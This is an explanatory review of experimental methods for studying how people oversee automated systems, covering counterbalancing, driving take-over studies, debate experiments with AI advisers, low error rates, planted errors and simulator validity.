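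A fixed training time is easy to schedule, but slow learners start the experiment less skilled than everyone else. Hock and colleagues instead suggest training each driver until she reaches a threshold on a measure such as lane keeping. They also suggest quizzing participants on what the system does in particular situations. With a threshold, however, slower learners spend longer in the simulator, which makes them more tired and more likely to feel sick, and anyone who never reaches it drops out of the sample.

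Hock and colleagues advise telling participants beforehand what the system can and can't do, and leaving out technical details. If researchers mention that a car has radar, some participants will infer that it copes well with fog, and others won't.

### Balancing the order

People change as they repeat a task. Suppose each driver goes through four scenarios, A to D, and practice makes her 0.3 seconds faster each time. If everyone takes them in alphabetical order, drivers will seem 0.9 seconds faster in D than in A even if the scenarios are equally hard. Counterbalancing prevents this by giving different people different orders. With four scenarios there are 24 possible orders, but four are enough if they form a suitable Latin square, an arrangement in which each scenario appears once in every row and once in every column:

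| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Group 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Group 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each of the four scenarios comes first for one group, second for another, and so on. The practice effects in the four positions are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 seconds, so every scenario's average includes the same 0.45-second practice effect, which cancels out when the researcher compares the scenarios.

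This square also deals with effects that carry over from one scenario to the next. If B is a near-crash, drivers may be unusually careful in the next scenario. In the table, B comes immediately before D in Group 1, before C in Group 2 and before A in Group 3, so each of the others is affected once. A simpler square that shifts the letters one place for each group (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) balances the positions, but C follows B in three of the four groups. Neither square helps if practice speeds people up much more in one scenario than in another.

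In a study by Chiatti and colleagues, participants said after each video whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but verify its output, or delegate fully. The odds of choosing an option closer to full delegation rose by 22% with each video. But the first 31 participants had all seen the videos in the same order, so for them the effect of experience was confounded with the effect of the particular videos, a problem that counterbalancing prevents. Chiatti and colleagues randomized the order for the later 25 participants and reran the analysis with a separate term for each video.

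### A complete protocol from Delft

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, combined several of these methods in an experiment with 57 drivers at Delft University of Technology. After a briefing and a ten-minute practice drive, each driver went through nine scenarios, which combined three levels of traffic with three levels of a memory task. Every scenario ran as follows:

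1. The car drives itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the driver does the memory task.
2. At a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after automated driving starts, the car gives a take-over request, with three beeps and a message on the windscreen. It is then 7 seconds from a crash scene in its lane, a time budget that many studies use and some researchers criticize.
3. The driver stops the memory task, takes control, moves into the left lane, passes the crash scene and returns to the right lane.
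4. She hands control back to the car, then takes a break and answers questions about the takeover.

At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels 194 m in 7 seconds. A Latin square set the order of the nine scenarios, although 57 drivers can't be divided equally among nine orders.

The random timing stops drivers from counting down to a fixed moment, but they can still learn the range. If every moment between 30 and 60 seconds is equally likely, the chance that the request comes within the next five seconds is one in six at 30 seconds and one in three at 45. A driver who has heard nothing by 55 seconds can be sure that the request will come within five seconds. Researchers can keep the chance constant by drawing the waiting times from an exponential distribution, but some waits will then be very long. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some learning or anticipation may remain.

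Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) appear to describe the same experiment in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, and they explain the missing data. They analysed 466 of the 513 takeovers, excluding 31 because of incomplete questionnaires or faulty equipment and 16 because the driver took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switches modes.

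### Why the right answer has to be known

In a take-over experiment, the researcher can easily know the right answer because she puts the crash scene in the road. For tasks that depend on judgement, she needs cases whose answers are settled, perhaps because experts agree or because later events showed who was right. Alternatively, she can insert an error into a correct output.

All of these methods favour errors that are easy to judge. Cases on which experts disagree tend to drop out, and invented errors have to be indisputable. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of clear errors and 40% of borderline ones. If half the errors in practice are borderline, her real hit rate is 65%, but an experiment with only clear errors would put it at 90%.

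The selection can also affect which kinds of question a study includes. Chiatti and colleagues used only questions about the order of events in a video. They sensibly left out questions that asked for a prediction, because the clips did not show the evidence participants would have needed to check the answers fairly. But predictions are a large part of what automated systems produce in practice, and someone overseeing a credit score has to judge it before anyone knows the outcome.

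### Hiding information from the overseer

Researchers can study how people supervise systems that know more than they do by choosing questions whose answers the researchers know and hiding the evidence from the overseer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked people to judge the answers to hard questions about a text they had not read. Two people who had read it argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and could show the judge short quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

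In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges who had not seen the text were 88% accurate with a debate and 60% accurate without help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had earlier reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* that people did about equally well with or without the debaters' arguments. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how researchers set up the debate.

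The judge in these experiments could settle the question herself if she were allowed to read the text, and a relevant quotation may be all she needs. Someone who oversees a system with better medical or mathematical knowledge than her own might have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning, so hiding a text has low psychological fidelity for that situation. Judges also have no opinion to defend about a story they have never read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by using claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which its judges already had views. People again judged more accurately with two opposing AI advisers than with one.

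### Cases are a sample too

Brunswik's argument for representative design also affects how researchers should analyse their results, because the cases in an experiment are a sample just as the participants are. A simple model of a single result is:

outcome = condition effect + person effect + case effect + error

The condition effect is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how much a new display helps. The person effect reflects that some overseers are better than others, and the case effect reflects that some failures are easier to spot than others. The error term covers everything else, including luck.

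Differences between participants can be very large. In Chiatti and colleagues' analysis of how much people would delegate, these differences had a standard deviation of 4.4 on the model's log-odds scale, even after adjustment for each person's trust in the system. In such a model, the standard deviation of random variation from trial to trial is fixed at only 1.8.

If researchers drop the case effect, they can mistake a difference between cases for a difference between conditions. Suppose 200 people use an old display, another 200 use a new one, and each group sees a different set of five failures. The new display makes no difference, and everyone is equally skilled. The average hit rate is 60%, and the failures vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. By chance, one set will usually be easier than the other, and the gap between the sets has a standard deviation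 of about 9.5 points.

If researchers ignore the cases in their analysis, they treat this as 1,000 independent decisions per display, and any difference above about 4.3 points would count as statistically significant. They would then report an effect that does not exist in about two out of three such experiments. Recruiting more people would make this worse, because the threshold for significance would fall while the gap between the two sets of failures stayed the same.

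Showing the same failures with both displays removes much of the problem, because the difficulty of each failure then affects both groups. But a display may help with some failures and not with others. Radlmayr and colleagues' experiment illustrates this with four traffic situations. All four gave drivers 7 seconds, yet 15 of the 19 collisions happened in the one where cars blocked the lanes on both sides. In that situation, drivers who had been doing a memory task took longer to respond than those who had been doing a visual task (2.92 seconds against 2.71). When the crash scene was in the right lane and there was no other traffic, the drivers who had been doing the visual task were slower (2.39 seconds against 1.93). With about 15 drivers per group, these differences could be due to chance. But a researcher who had used only one situation could have found either task to slow drivers more,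 depending on the situation.

To generalize to failures the study did not include, researchers need a reasonable number of different failures and an analysis that treats both participants and failures as random samples. This is hard in a driving simulator, where each failure takes several minutes to present and makes the next one less surprising.

### What standardizing takes away

Most of these methods make participants comparable by fixing when they act and what they look at. In Faas and colleagues' drone study, an alarm alerted the overseer when something was wrong, and a list showed her what she could do about it. Drivers in the Delft experiment had instructions to respond as soon as they heard the request. Radlmayr and colleagues made the crash scene appear at the same moment as the warning, so even a driver watching the road could not have seen it earlier.

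Some of the excluded data came from people who were overseeing the system on their own initiative. A driver who takes control before the car asks her to may have noticed something, but there is no reaction time to measure because she acted before the request. In the Iowa study, a driver who kept her eyes on the road at the critical moment did not produce usable data either. Hock and colleagues cite a common criticism that simulators show what people can do, not what they choose to do. Standardizing the task adds to this problem by removing many of the choices.

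In much office work, deciding what to check is most of the job. A credit officer with 60 scored applications and time to examine 15 has to choose which ones to open. Her hit rate across all the wrong scores is the product of two numbers:

overall hit rate = share of wrong scores she checks × share of those she catches

If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the files she opens, but opens only a quarter of the files that contain errors, her overall hit rate is 20%. In an experiment where she had to judge the score in every file, her measured hit rate would be 80%. To measure the overall rate, researchers have to let participants choose which files to open and must record those choices, even though each participant will then see different evidence.

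## How often the system fails in the laboratory and in use

When overseers choose which files to open and how closely to check them, they rely partly on how often they expect to find an error. In an experiment they may see one every few minutes, whereas at work they may go weeks without seeing one.

### Why experiments contain so many failures

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students checked an automated adviser's choice between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 200 missions. The adviser was right 75% of the time, so each student saw about 50 wrong recommendations. The researchers wanted the adviser to be accurate enough for people to rely on, a threshold earlier work put at about 70%, but they also needed enough errors for statistical analysis.

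For a student who catches 70% of the adviser's errors, a hit rate measured over 50 errors has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If the adviser had failed 1% of the time, the student would have seen only two errors. Reaching 50 would have taken 5,000 missions, or up to 35 hours at the task's limit of 25 seconds each.

Real systems can fail even less often, and the rate depends on the kind of failure. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled studies of AI systems reading mammograms from 447,676 real screening examinations. At the strictest setting for flagging a scan, the pooled proportions were 10.8% for false positives and 0.12% for false negatives. At the loosest setting, they were 72% and 0.02%. A radiologist overseeing such a system would see false alarms every day and a missed cancer very rarely, so a single failure rate would not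 accurately describe her experience.

Staging many failures also changes how people behave, as with the driver whose car fails every two minutes. Participants expect errors, get practice at recognising them, and never sit through the long stretches of correct output in which attention drifts. These changes probably raise the hit rate. Expectation can have a large effect even when a person's skill and attention stay the same.

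### What rarity does to an ideal overseer

Consider an overseer who knows how often the system fails and what each kind of mistake costs, and who always keeps the expected cost as low as possible. She should reject an output whenever accepting it would cost more on average. If p is the failure rate, this means rejecting an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one:

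β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

β is her decision threshold. Her criterion and her two rates follow from it:

c = ln(β) / d′

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the inverse of Z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. When both kinds of mistake are equally serious, β is the ratio of right to wrong outputs. Sensitivity is 2 in every row of the table. At a 30% failure rate, β is 70/30, or 2.33, so the criterion is 0.42 and the hit rate is about 72%. At a 1% failure rate, β is 99, so the criterion is 2.30 and the hit rate is about 10%.

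| Failure rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 2.33 | 0.42 | 71.8% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 1.10 | 46.1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 2.30 | 9.7% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 | 1.98 | 0.34 | 74.5% | 9.0% |
| 30% | 50 | 0.05 | −1.53 | 99.4% | 70.3% |

The share of errors caught falls from 72% to 10% without any loss of skill. Among 1,000 outputs with 10 errors, this overseer catches one error and misses nine. That is the best she can do if missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct output, and it is only slightly better than accepting everything.

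If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the hit rate at a 1% failure rate returns to about 75%. But the overseer then overrules about 89 correct outputs in every 1,000 to catch seven or eight wrong ones, which an employer may not tolerate. The last row combines the same stakes with a typical laboratory failure rate, and the ideal overseer catches nearly every wrong output. So an experiment that reproduced the real stakes but not the real failure rate would still give too high a hit rate.

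These figures were calculated for an ideal observer, not measured in people. Real overseers rarely know the failure rate, and no one tells them how much weight to give each mistake. The calculation gives the direction and rough size of the expected effect, which can be compared with what people do.

### Rare targets in search experiments

Most of the measurements come from visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. Researchers vary the prevalence, which is the share of images that contain a target. The target corresponds to a system's error, although a searcher inspects the image herself, while an overseer checks a machine's verdict on it. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made it widely known among psychologists that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening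 task in which cutting prevalence from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a prevalence of about half. At low prevalence, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher, while sensitivity differed by 0.13, which could be due to chance. This matches the ideal-observer calculation, in which rarity changes only the criterion. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices in this respect.

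The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying effects.

Telling participants after each image whether they had been right also increased the shift in their criterion by about one standard deviation, compared with giving no feedback. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratories with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect of rarity, since many workplaces give little or none. They also cite experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells in which the usual shift appeared only with feedback.

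People can adjust to a rate only if they have some idea of it, which they can get from feedback or from being told. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed data from students who sorted images of blood cells and knew the share of cancerous ones in each block. The students received no feedback in the main part of the experiment. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies an error that most of the voters make. Adding a second or third overseer may therefore not help much when errors are very rare and all the overseers know it.

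### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on specialists doing their normal work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the screening workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a three-hour laboratory session, in which half the cases had cancer.

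The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Their false-alarm rates were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that clinic readers missed.

These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.4 and a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic, compared with 1.8 and −0.28 in the laboratory. With only 50 cases of each kind, the difference in sensitivity may be due to chance, and pooling 14 readers who have different criteria also lowers the clinic figure. The criterion moved by 0.44 in the expected direction, but an ideal observer would have moved it much further. Lowering prevalence from 50% to 1% adds 4.6 to ln(β) if the importance of each kind of mistake stays the same, and at these sensitivities that means a shift of roughly 2.6 to 3.4. The importance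 probably did not stay the same, because a missed cancer matters far more in a clinic than in an experiment, and this would pull the criterion back down.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real, but interruptions and time pressure could explain some of it. Comparing high and low prevalence in a single setting was impractical. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with 50 cancers at 1% prevalence would need 5,000 mammograms, or about 150 hours per reader at the pace of the three-hour session.

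David Gur and colleagues appeared to find the opposite in 2003. Evans and colleagues report that prevalence did not change the area under the curve in that laboratory experiment. This area, a standard measure in radiology, is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. It does not depend on where readers set their criterion, so a shift in criterion leaves it unchanged. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a criterion shift. The two teams' results are therefore compatible. A reader study can correctly show that prevalence has little effect on skill and still give a poor estimate of how many cancers the same readers would miss at work.

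A computer aid can worsen the effect of rarity. *The message matters* reviews studies in which readers missed more cancers when an aid failed to mark them than when they had no aid.

### The first failure after a run of good advice

Seeing an automated system fail even once may change how a person behaves. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, with engineering students in a microworld that simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the student could check against tank levels and flow readings before ordering a repair.

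In the first experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who used it, 18 (43%) ordered the wrong repair, although the researchers had warned them to check. Of 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but they spent no longer on the readings than usual.

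The second experiment varied how many correct diagnoses came just before the final error and whether the aid had also failed at the start of the session. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses just before the error | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong advice in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for those who had seen one failure. The number of correct diagnoses in a row made no significant difference. This result is weak evidence about real use, because even 20 correct diagnoses in two hours is very little experience. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects normally build up over months or years.

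One early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Over a two-hour session, students who had seen the failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and the difference persisted even as their trust in the aid recovered. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving study, trust fell after the first automation failure but was already rising ten seconds after the second ended. If a researcher stages ten failures per participant and averages the results, nine of the ten measurements come from people who already know that the system fails.

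### Varying the error rate of AI advice

Early errors do not always have a lasting effect. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected tables of emissions data that an AI had already annotated. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens had no effect on how they handled the next seven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appears to describe the same experiment, in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. The result of the life-support study may differ because a wrong repair there left a red warning light on, so nobody could overlook the failure.

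How researchers mix error rates may also matter. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* used a shape-sorting task with aids of high and low reliability. Reliability affected performance when the two aids came in separate blocks, but the effect was smaller when they were mixed at random. Participants probably need a stable error rate before they can adapt to it, which is an argument for giving each person only one rate.

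When people do adapt, they seem to adapt only partly. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes research on diagnostic aids as showing that people depend more on an aid when it is more reliable, but less than its reliability warrants. The radiologists' small criterion shift fits this pattern.

The failure rate can also change which display looks better, which is a bigger problem for researchers than a hit rate that is uniformly too high. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2023 experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block how reliable the adviser would be. Showing more of the adviser's reasoning helped people reject wrong advice when reliability was low. When reliability was high, people rejected less of the wrong advice, and the extra information did not help them reject more. A laboratory that tested the display only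 with an unreliable adviser would recommend it for a benefit that might disappear in use.

Some newer studies measure how much people rely on an AI rather than whether they detect its errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varies how many errors people see and whether they occur on easy or hard tasks, then records how much people bid to use the AI afterward. Its preregistered hypotheses were that people would bid less after seeing more errors, or errors on easier tasks. A bid shows how useful someone thinks the AI is, but people who bid the same amount may catch very different numbers of errors.

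### Attention over long sessions

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Any experiment that ends within half an hour does not capture most of that decline.

The effects of rarity and lapses of attention are hard to separate. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials and asked how often their minds wandered. They concluded that people missed rare targets mainly because their minds wandered. A change of criterion alone does not easily explain this, because a person whose mind is wandering gathers less evidence, which should lower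 her sensitivity. Both processes may operate, and a study that reports only misses cannot distinguish them.

Long sessions reduce some kinds of checking more than others. During the two hours of correct diagnoses in the first life-support experiment, students kept opening about 93% of the readings necessary to verify the aid, and cut back only on readings that were useful but not necessary. But they handled a fault every six or seven minutes and had other tasks in between, so their work was less monotonous than that of an overseer who only watches for hours.

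### What the remedies cost

The cleanest way to measure a first failure is to stage just one per participant, late in the session. Manzey and colleagues did this in two of their groups and told everyone that the session would run for five blocks, so that nobody could guess when it would end. But one failure per person gives imprecise estimates. If 9 of 44 people make an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. With one failure each, a researcher needs about 150 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new display raises the hit rate from 60% to 75%. Researchers can recruit that many online volunteers, but hardly that many radiologists or pilots.

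Longer sessions reproduce the monotony of real use and allow failures to be rarer. They also tire people and cost more, and more participants drop out. Even a full day gives someone only a small part of the experience she would gain over months with a system that nearly always works.

In principle, researchers could keep the failure rate high and change the penalties instead. The ideal overseer has a β of 1.98 when the system fails 1% of the time and the penalty for a miss is 50 times that for a false alarm. At a 30% failure rate, a penalty ratio of about 1.2 to 1 would give her the same β, and so the same hit rate. Participants are not ideal observers, however, and points or small payments may not change their behavior as the formula requires. The method also does not address the effects of practice or boredom.

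Planting known errors in real work comes closest to measuring what happens in practice, but it takes a lot of preparation. For each planted mammogram, Evans and colleagues had to invent a name, a date of birth and an identification number, attach a plausible history, and keep the case out of the official record. The radiologists had to consent beforehand without knowing which cases were planted. After nine months, each case had been read only once, which was enough to calculate a miss rate for the whole practice but not for any individual radiologist.

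Planted errors also raise the failure rate that the researcher is trying to keep unchanged. Evans and colleagues considered the rise from 0.3% to 1% too small to matter, and no radiologist reported spotting a planted case. But for the ideal overseer with a sensitivity of 2 and a 50-to-1 cost ratio, that rise would increase the hit rate from 52% to 75%. The method therefore depends on people not noticing the higher rate.

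When people do notice the planted items, they handle the real ones differently. Epping and colleagues ran contests on a commercial platform where 290 people labelled blood cells. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. Among the remaining images, the share showing cancerous cells was always 20%. When the share was also 20% among the known images, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the others. When half of the known images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the others but raised more false alarms. This may be a cheap improvement for an employer, but a researcher who uses planted items to measure how people normally perform changes that performance.

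Airports already test screeners routinely with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have caught one. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested planted targets on students who searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding trials with planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 69% to 74%, with hardly any false alarms. Results on false alarms differ between tasks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and those bursts also produced more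 false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

The benefit was also narrow. When every planted target in Becker and colleagues' study was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other target letter. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often. An organisation that plants the errors it already knows about may therefore see a reassuring hit rate for those errors, while its overseers get no better at catching the kinds of failure nobody thought to plant.

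## Driving simulators compared with real roads

Studies of how people oversee automated cars rely mainly on simulators, because making a car fail on a public motorway could injure people. Researchers did not face this problem when they hid old mammograms in a hospital's workload, since missing one harmed nobody. The value of simulator studies depends on whether people behave in a simulator as they do on the road.

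### Absolute and relative validity

Suppose researchers test two warning sounds, A and B, in a simulator and on the road. Their measure, y, is the average time drivers take to resume control. The simulator has absolute validity for this measure if it gives the same values as the road:

y(A, sim) = y(A, road) and y(B, sim) = y(B, road)

It has relative validity if going from A to B changes the measure in the same direction and by roughly the same proportion:

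[y(B, sim) − y(A, sim)] / y(A, sim) ≈ [y(B, road) − y(A, road)] / y(A, road)

If the second sound cuts the average from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds in the simulator and from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds on the road, the reduction is 25% in both. The simulator then has relative validity but not absolute validity. A carmaker could use the simulator to choose between the two sounds, but would get the wrong answer using it to decide how many seconds of warning drivers need.

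G. J. Blaauw distinguished absolute from relative validity in a 1982 study that compared a simulator with an instrumented car. For relative validity, he required only that differences between conditions have the same order and direction in both settings. *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2015) reports that some later researchers also require the differences to be the same size, so a claim of relative validity can mean different things in different studies.

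Whether simulator results match those from real roads can also depend on the measure. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, people drove in a simulator and on the road after taking a placebo or dronabinol, a form of THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. The study measured weaving, which is the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, and following delay, which is how long drivers took to respond when the car ahead changed speed.

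| Measure | Setting | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving (cm) | Road | 19.6 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Weaving (cm) | Simulator | 20.3 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Following delay (s) | Road | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Following delay (s) | Simulator | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

Weaving in the simulator was close to that on the road, and the larger dose increased it by 13% on the road and 15% in the simulator. Following delays were significantly shorter in the simulator, which rules out absolute validity for that measure. The larger dose increased these delays by similar proportions (16% on the road and 19% in the simulator), but the smaller dose increased them by 35% on the road and only 5% in the simulator. This part of the analysis included about a dozen drivers, so that mismatch could be due to chance.

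The researchers took the lack of a significant difference in weaving as support for absolute validity. This is a weak test, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. An equivalence test is stricter, because the researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is very probably smaller.

### Moving platforms, test tracks and hidden drivers

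A fixed-base simulator stands still, so drivers see the road move but feel no acceleration. It can range from a seat in front of three screens to a complete car surrounded by projections. A moving-base simulator tilts and shifts the driver to imitate braking and cornering. The German carmaker Daimler has one that holds a whole car inside a dome. Six actuators move the dome while a sled carries it along a 12.5-metre rail.

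Even that rail can't fully reproduce ordinary driving. Copying a steady braking of 3 m/s² would use up 12 metres in less than three seconds, so the engineers scale forward and backward motion down to about a fifth of the real level. Smaller movements can also work better. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a recommendation to reproduce only 50% to 60% of the real motion.

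Klüver and colleagues compared five Daimler simulators with a real car. They recruited 310 people with an average age of about 50. Fifty-three drove a Mercedes on a motorway near Stuttgart, and the rest each used one simulator. Everyone followed a car travelling at 90 km/h and tried to stay 50 m behind it while doing tasks such as entering an address in the navigation system. The table shows the regression results as percentage differences from the real car.

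| Simulator | Weaving | Variation in gap to car ahead | Time per in-car task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving base, rail used for sideways motion | −10% | +53% | +11% |
| Moving base, rail used for forward motion | +10% | +47% | +14% |
| Fixed base, full car, 220° view | +30% | +95% | +14% |
| Fixed base, full car, 82° view | +44% | +114% | +21% |
| Fixed base, dashboard only, 83° view | +36% | +83% | +21% |

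The moving-base simulators matched real driving more closely than the fixed-base ones did on weaving and on the gap to the car ahead. A driver who looks down at a screen in a fixed-base simulator has no way to notice that she is drifting, because she can't feel the movement as she would in a moving car. Motion may not explain all of the difference in following, though, because drivers on the real motorway kept a shorter gap, perhaps to stop other cars from cutting in, and a shorter gap probably varies less.

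Klüver and colleagues concluded that all five simulators had relative validity for differences between the in-car tasks. The simulators were less reliable at reproducing differences between groups of drivers. In the fixed-base simulators, older participants weaved more than younger ones, and older women had particular difficulty. Age and sex made little difference on the road or in the moving-base simulators. A researcher with only a fixed-base simulator could therefore have reported a problem with older drivers that did not exist on the motorway.

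These participants steered and controlled their speed themselves, with every assistance system switched off, so the results provide little evidence about how quickly someone takes over from automation. Later researchers still use such findings to support work on automated cars. *Analysis of a Driving Simulator's Steering System*, a study of what happens when automation hands back control, justifies the fixed-base simulator partly by citing earlier evidence about weaving and following distance.

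Test tracks and Wizard of Oz cars avoid some of these problems because the participant sits in a real vehicle. On a track, researchers can put a soft dummy car in the lane and let a participant hit it. They can sometimes use Wizard of Oz cars in ordinary traffic, but the hidden driver who controls the car must keep everyone safe and so can't easily let a dangerous failure continue.

### Simulator sickness

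Some people get nausea, dizziness or eye strain in a simulator. Klüver and colleagues measured these symptoms with a standard questionnaire. The average symptom score was 6 after driving the real car and between 13 and 24 after the simulators. Drivers with more symptoms took longer over the in-car tasks and varied more in their distance from the car ahead, but they did not weave more. It isn't clear whether feeling sick made people drive worse or driving badly made them feel sick.

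People who feel very sick quit the simulator, and researchers usually drop them from the analysis. If they drive differently from those who stay, the remaining sample no longer represents everyone recruited. Klüver and colleagues cite a study of older drivers in which those who quit because of sickness had driven better than those who finished. If one driver in five quits, and those drivers would have resumed control a second faster than the rest, the average among those who finish is 0.2 seconds slower than it would have been for everyone recruited.

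Simulator sickness can also bias comparisons between conditions. A take-over scenario with hard braking and swerving probably causes more sickness than a gentle one, so more people may leave that group. The two groups then differ in who is left, even if the researcher assigned people to them at random.

Participants who stay in a simulator study despite feeling sick may also change how they drive. In a helicopter study that Klüver and colleagues cite, 67% of the pilots who reported sickness had adjusted their flying to avoid unpleasant manoeuvres. A driver who brakes gently to avoid nausea may look calm or slow, when on the road she would have braked hard. Klüver and colleagues recommend adjusting for sickness scores in the analysis, but this can't recover the missing data from people who dropped out.

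### The Southampton simulator and a Tesla on the motorway

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) is one of the few direct comparisons of automated driving in a simulator and on real roads. In the study, 26 people drove a fixed-base simulator at the University of Southampton, which had a 140-degree view and was built around a complete Jaguar. Another 12 people drove a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways in England with Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control.

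A recorded voice asked drivers in both groups to resume control or told them that automation was available. These messages came every 30 to 45 seconds, about 24 times in 20 minutes, so drivers always knew another was coming. There was no hazard ahead, and the researchers told drivers to respond only when they felt it was safe. In the Tesla, the messages came from a tablet beside the instruments, which an experimenter in the back seat controlled using the Wizard of Oz method.

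| Time in seconds | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming control, median | 4.56 | 3.08 |
| Resuming control, longest | 25.75 | 15.41 |
| Handing over control, median | 4.20 | 3.18 |
| Handing over control, longest | 23.88 | 25.16 |

Drivers took about 50% longer to resume control in the simulator than in the Tesla. The set-up as a whole therefore lacks absolute validity, but it is unclear how much of the difference came from the simulator, because the two groups had different controls. Simulator drivers had to find and press a button on a touch screen in the centre of the dashboard, while Tesla drivers could brake, turn the steering wheel or push a stalk beside it.

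The road drivers had also taken extended driver training, which the insurer required, and had used systems such as adaptive cruise control. The simulator drivers had no experience with such systems. A safety driver sat beside each road driver, ready to prompt her. The researchers also timed the two groups differently. They recorded when simulator drivers completed the action but read the road drivers' times from video of the Tesla's instrument display.

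Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge the differences in controls and experience, but they attribute most of the gap to the driving environment, partly because people may respond faster when the danger is real. Their main evidence is that two earlier comparisons found gaps of similar size. Those studies measured how people used in-car equipment, however, so they can't show how much the touch screen slowed drivers in this one.

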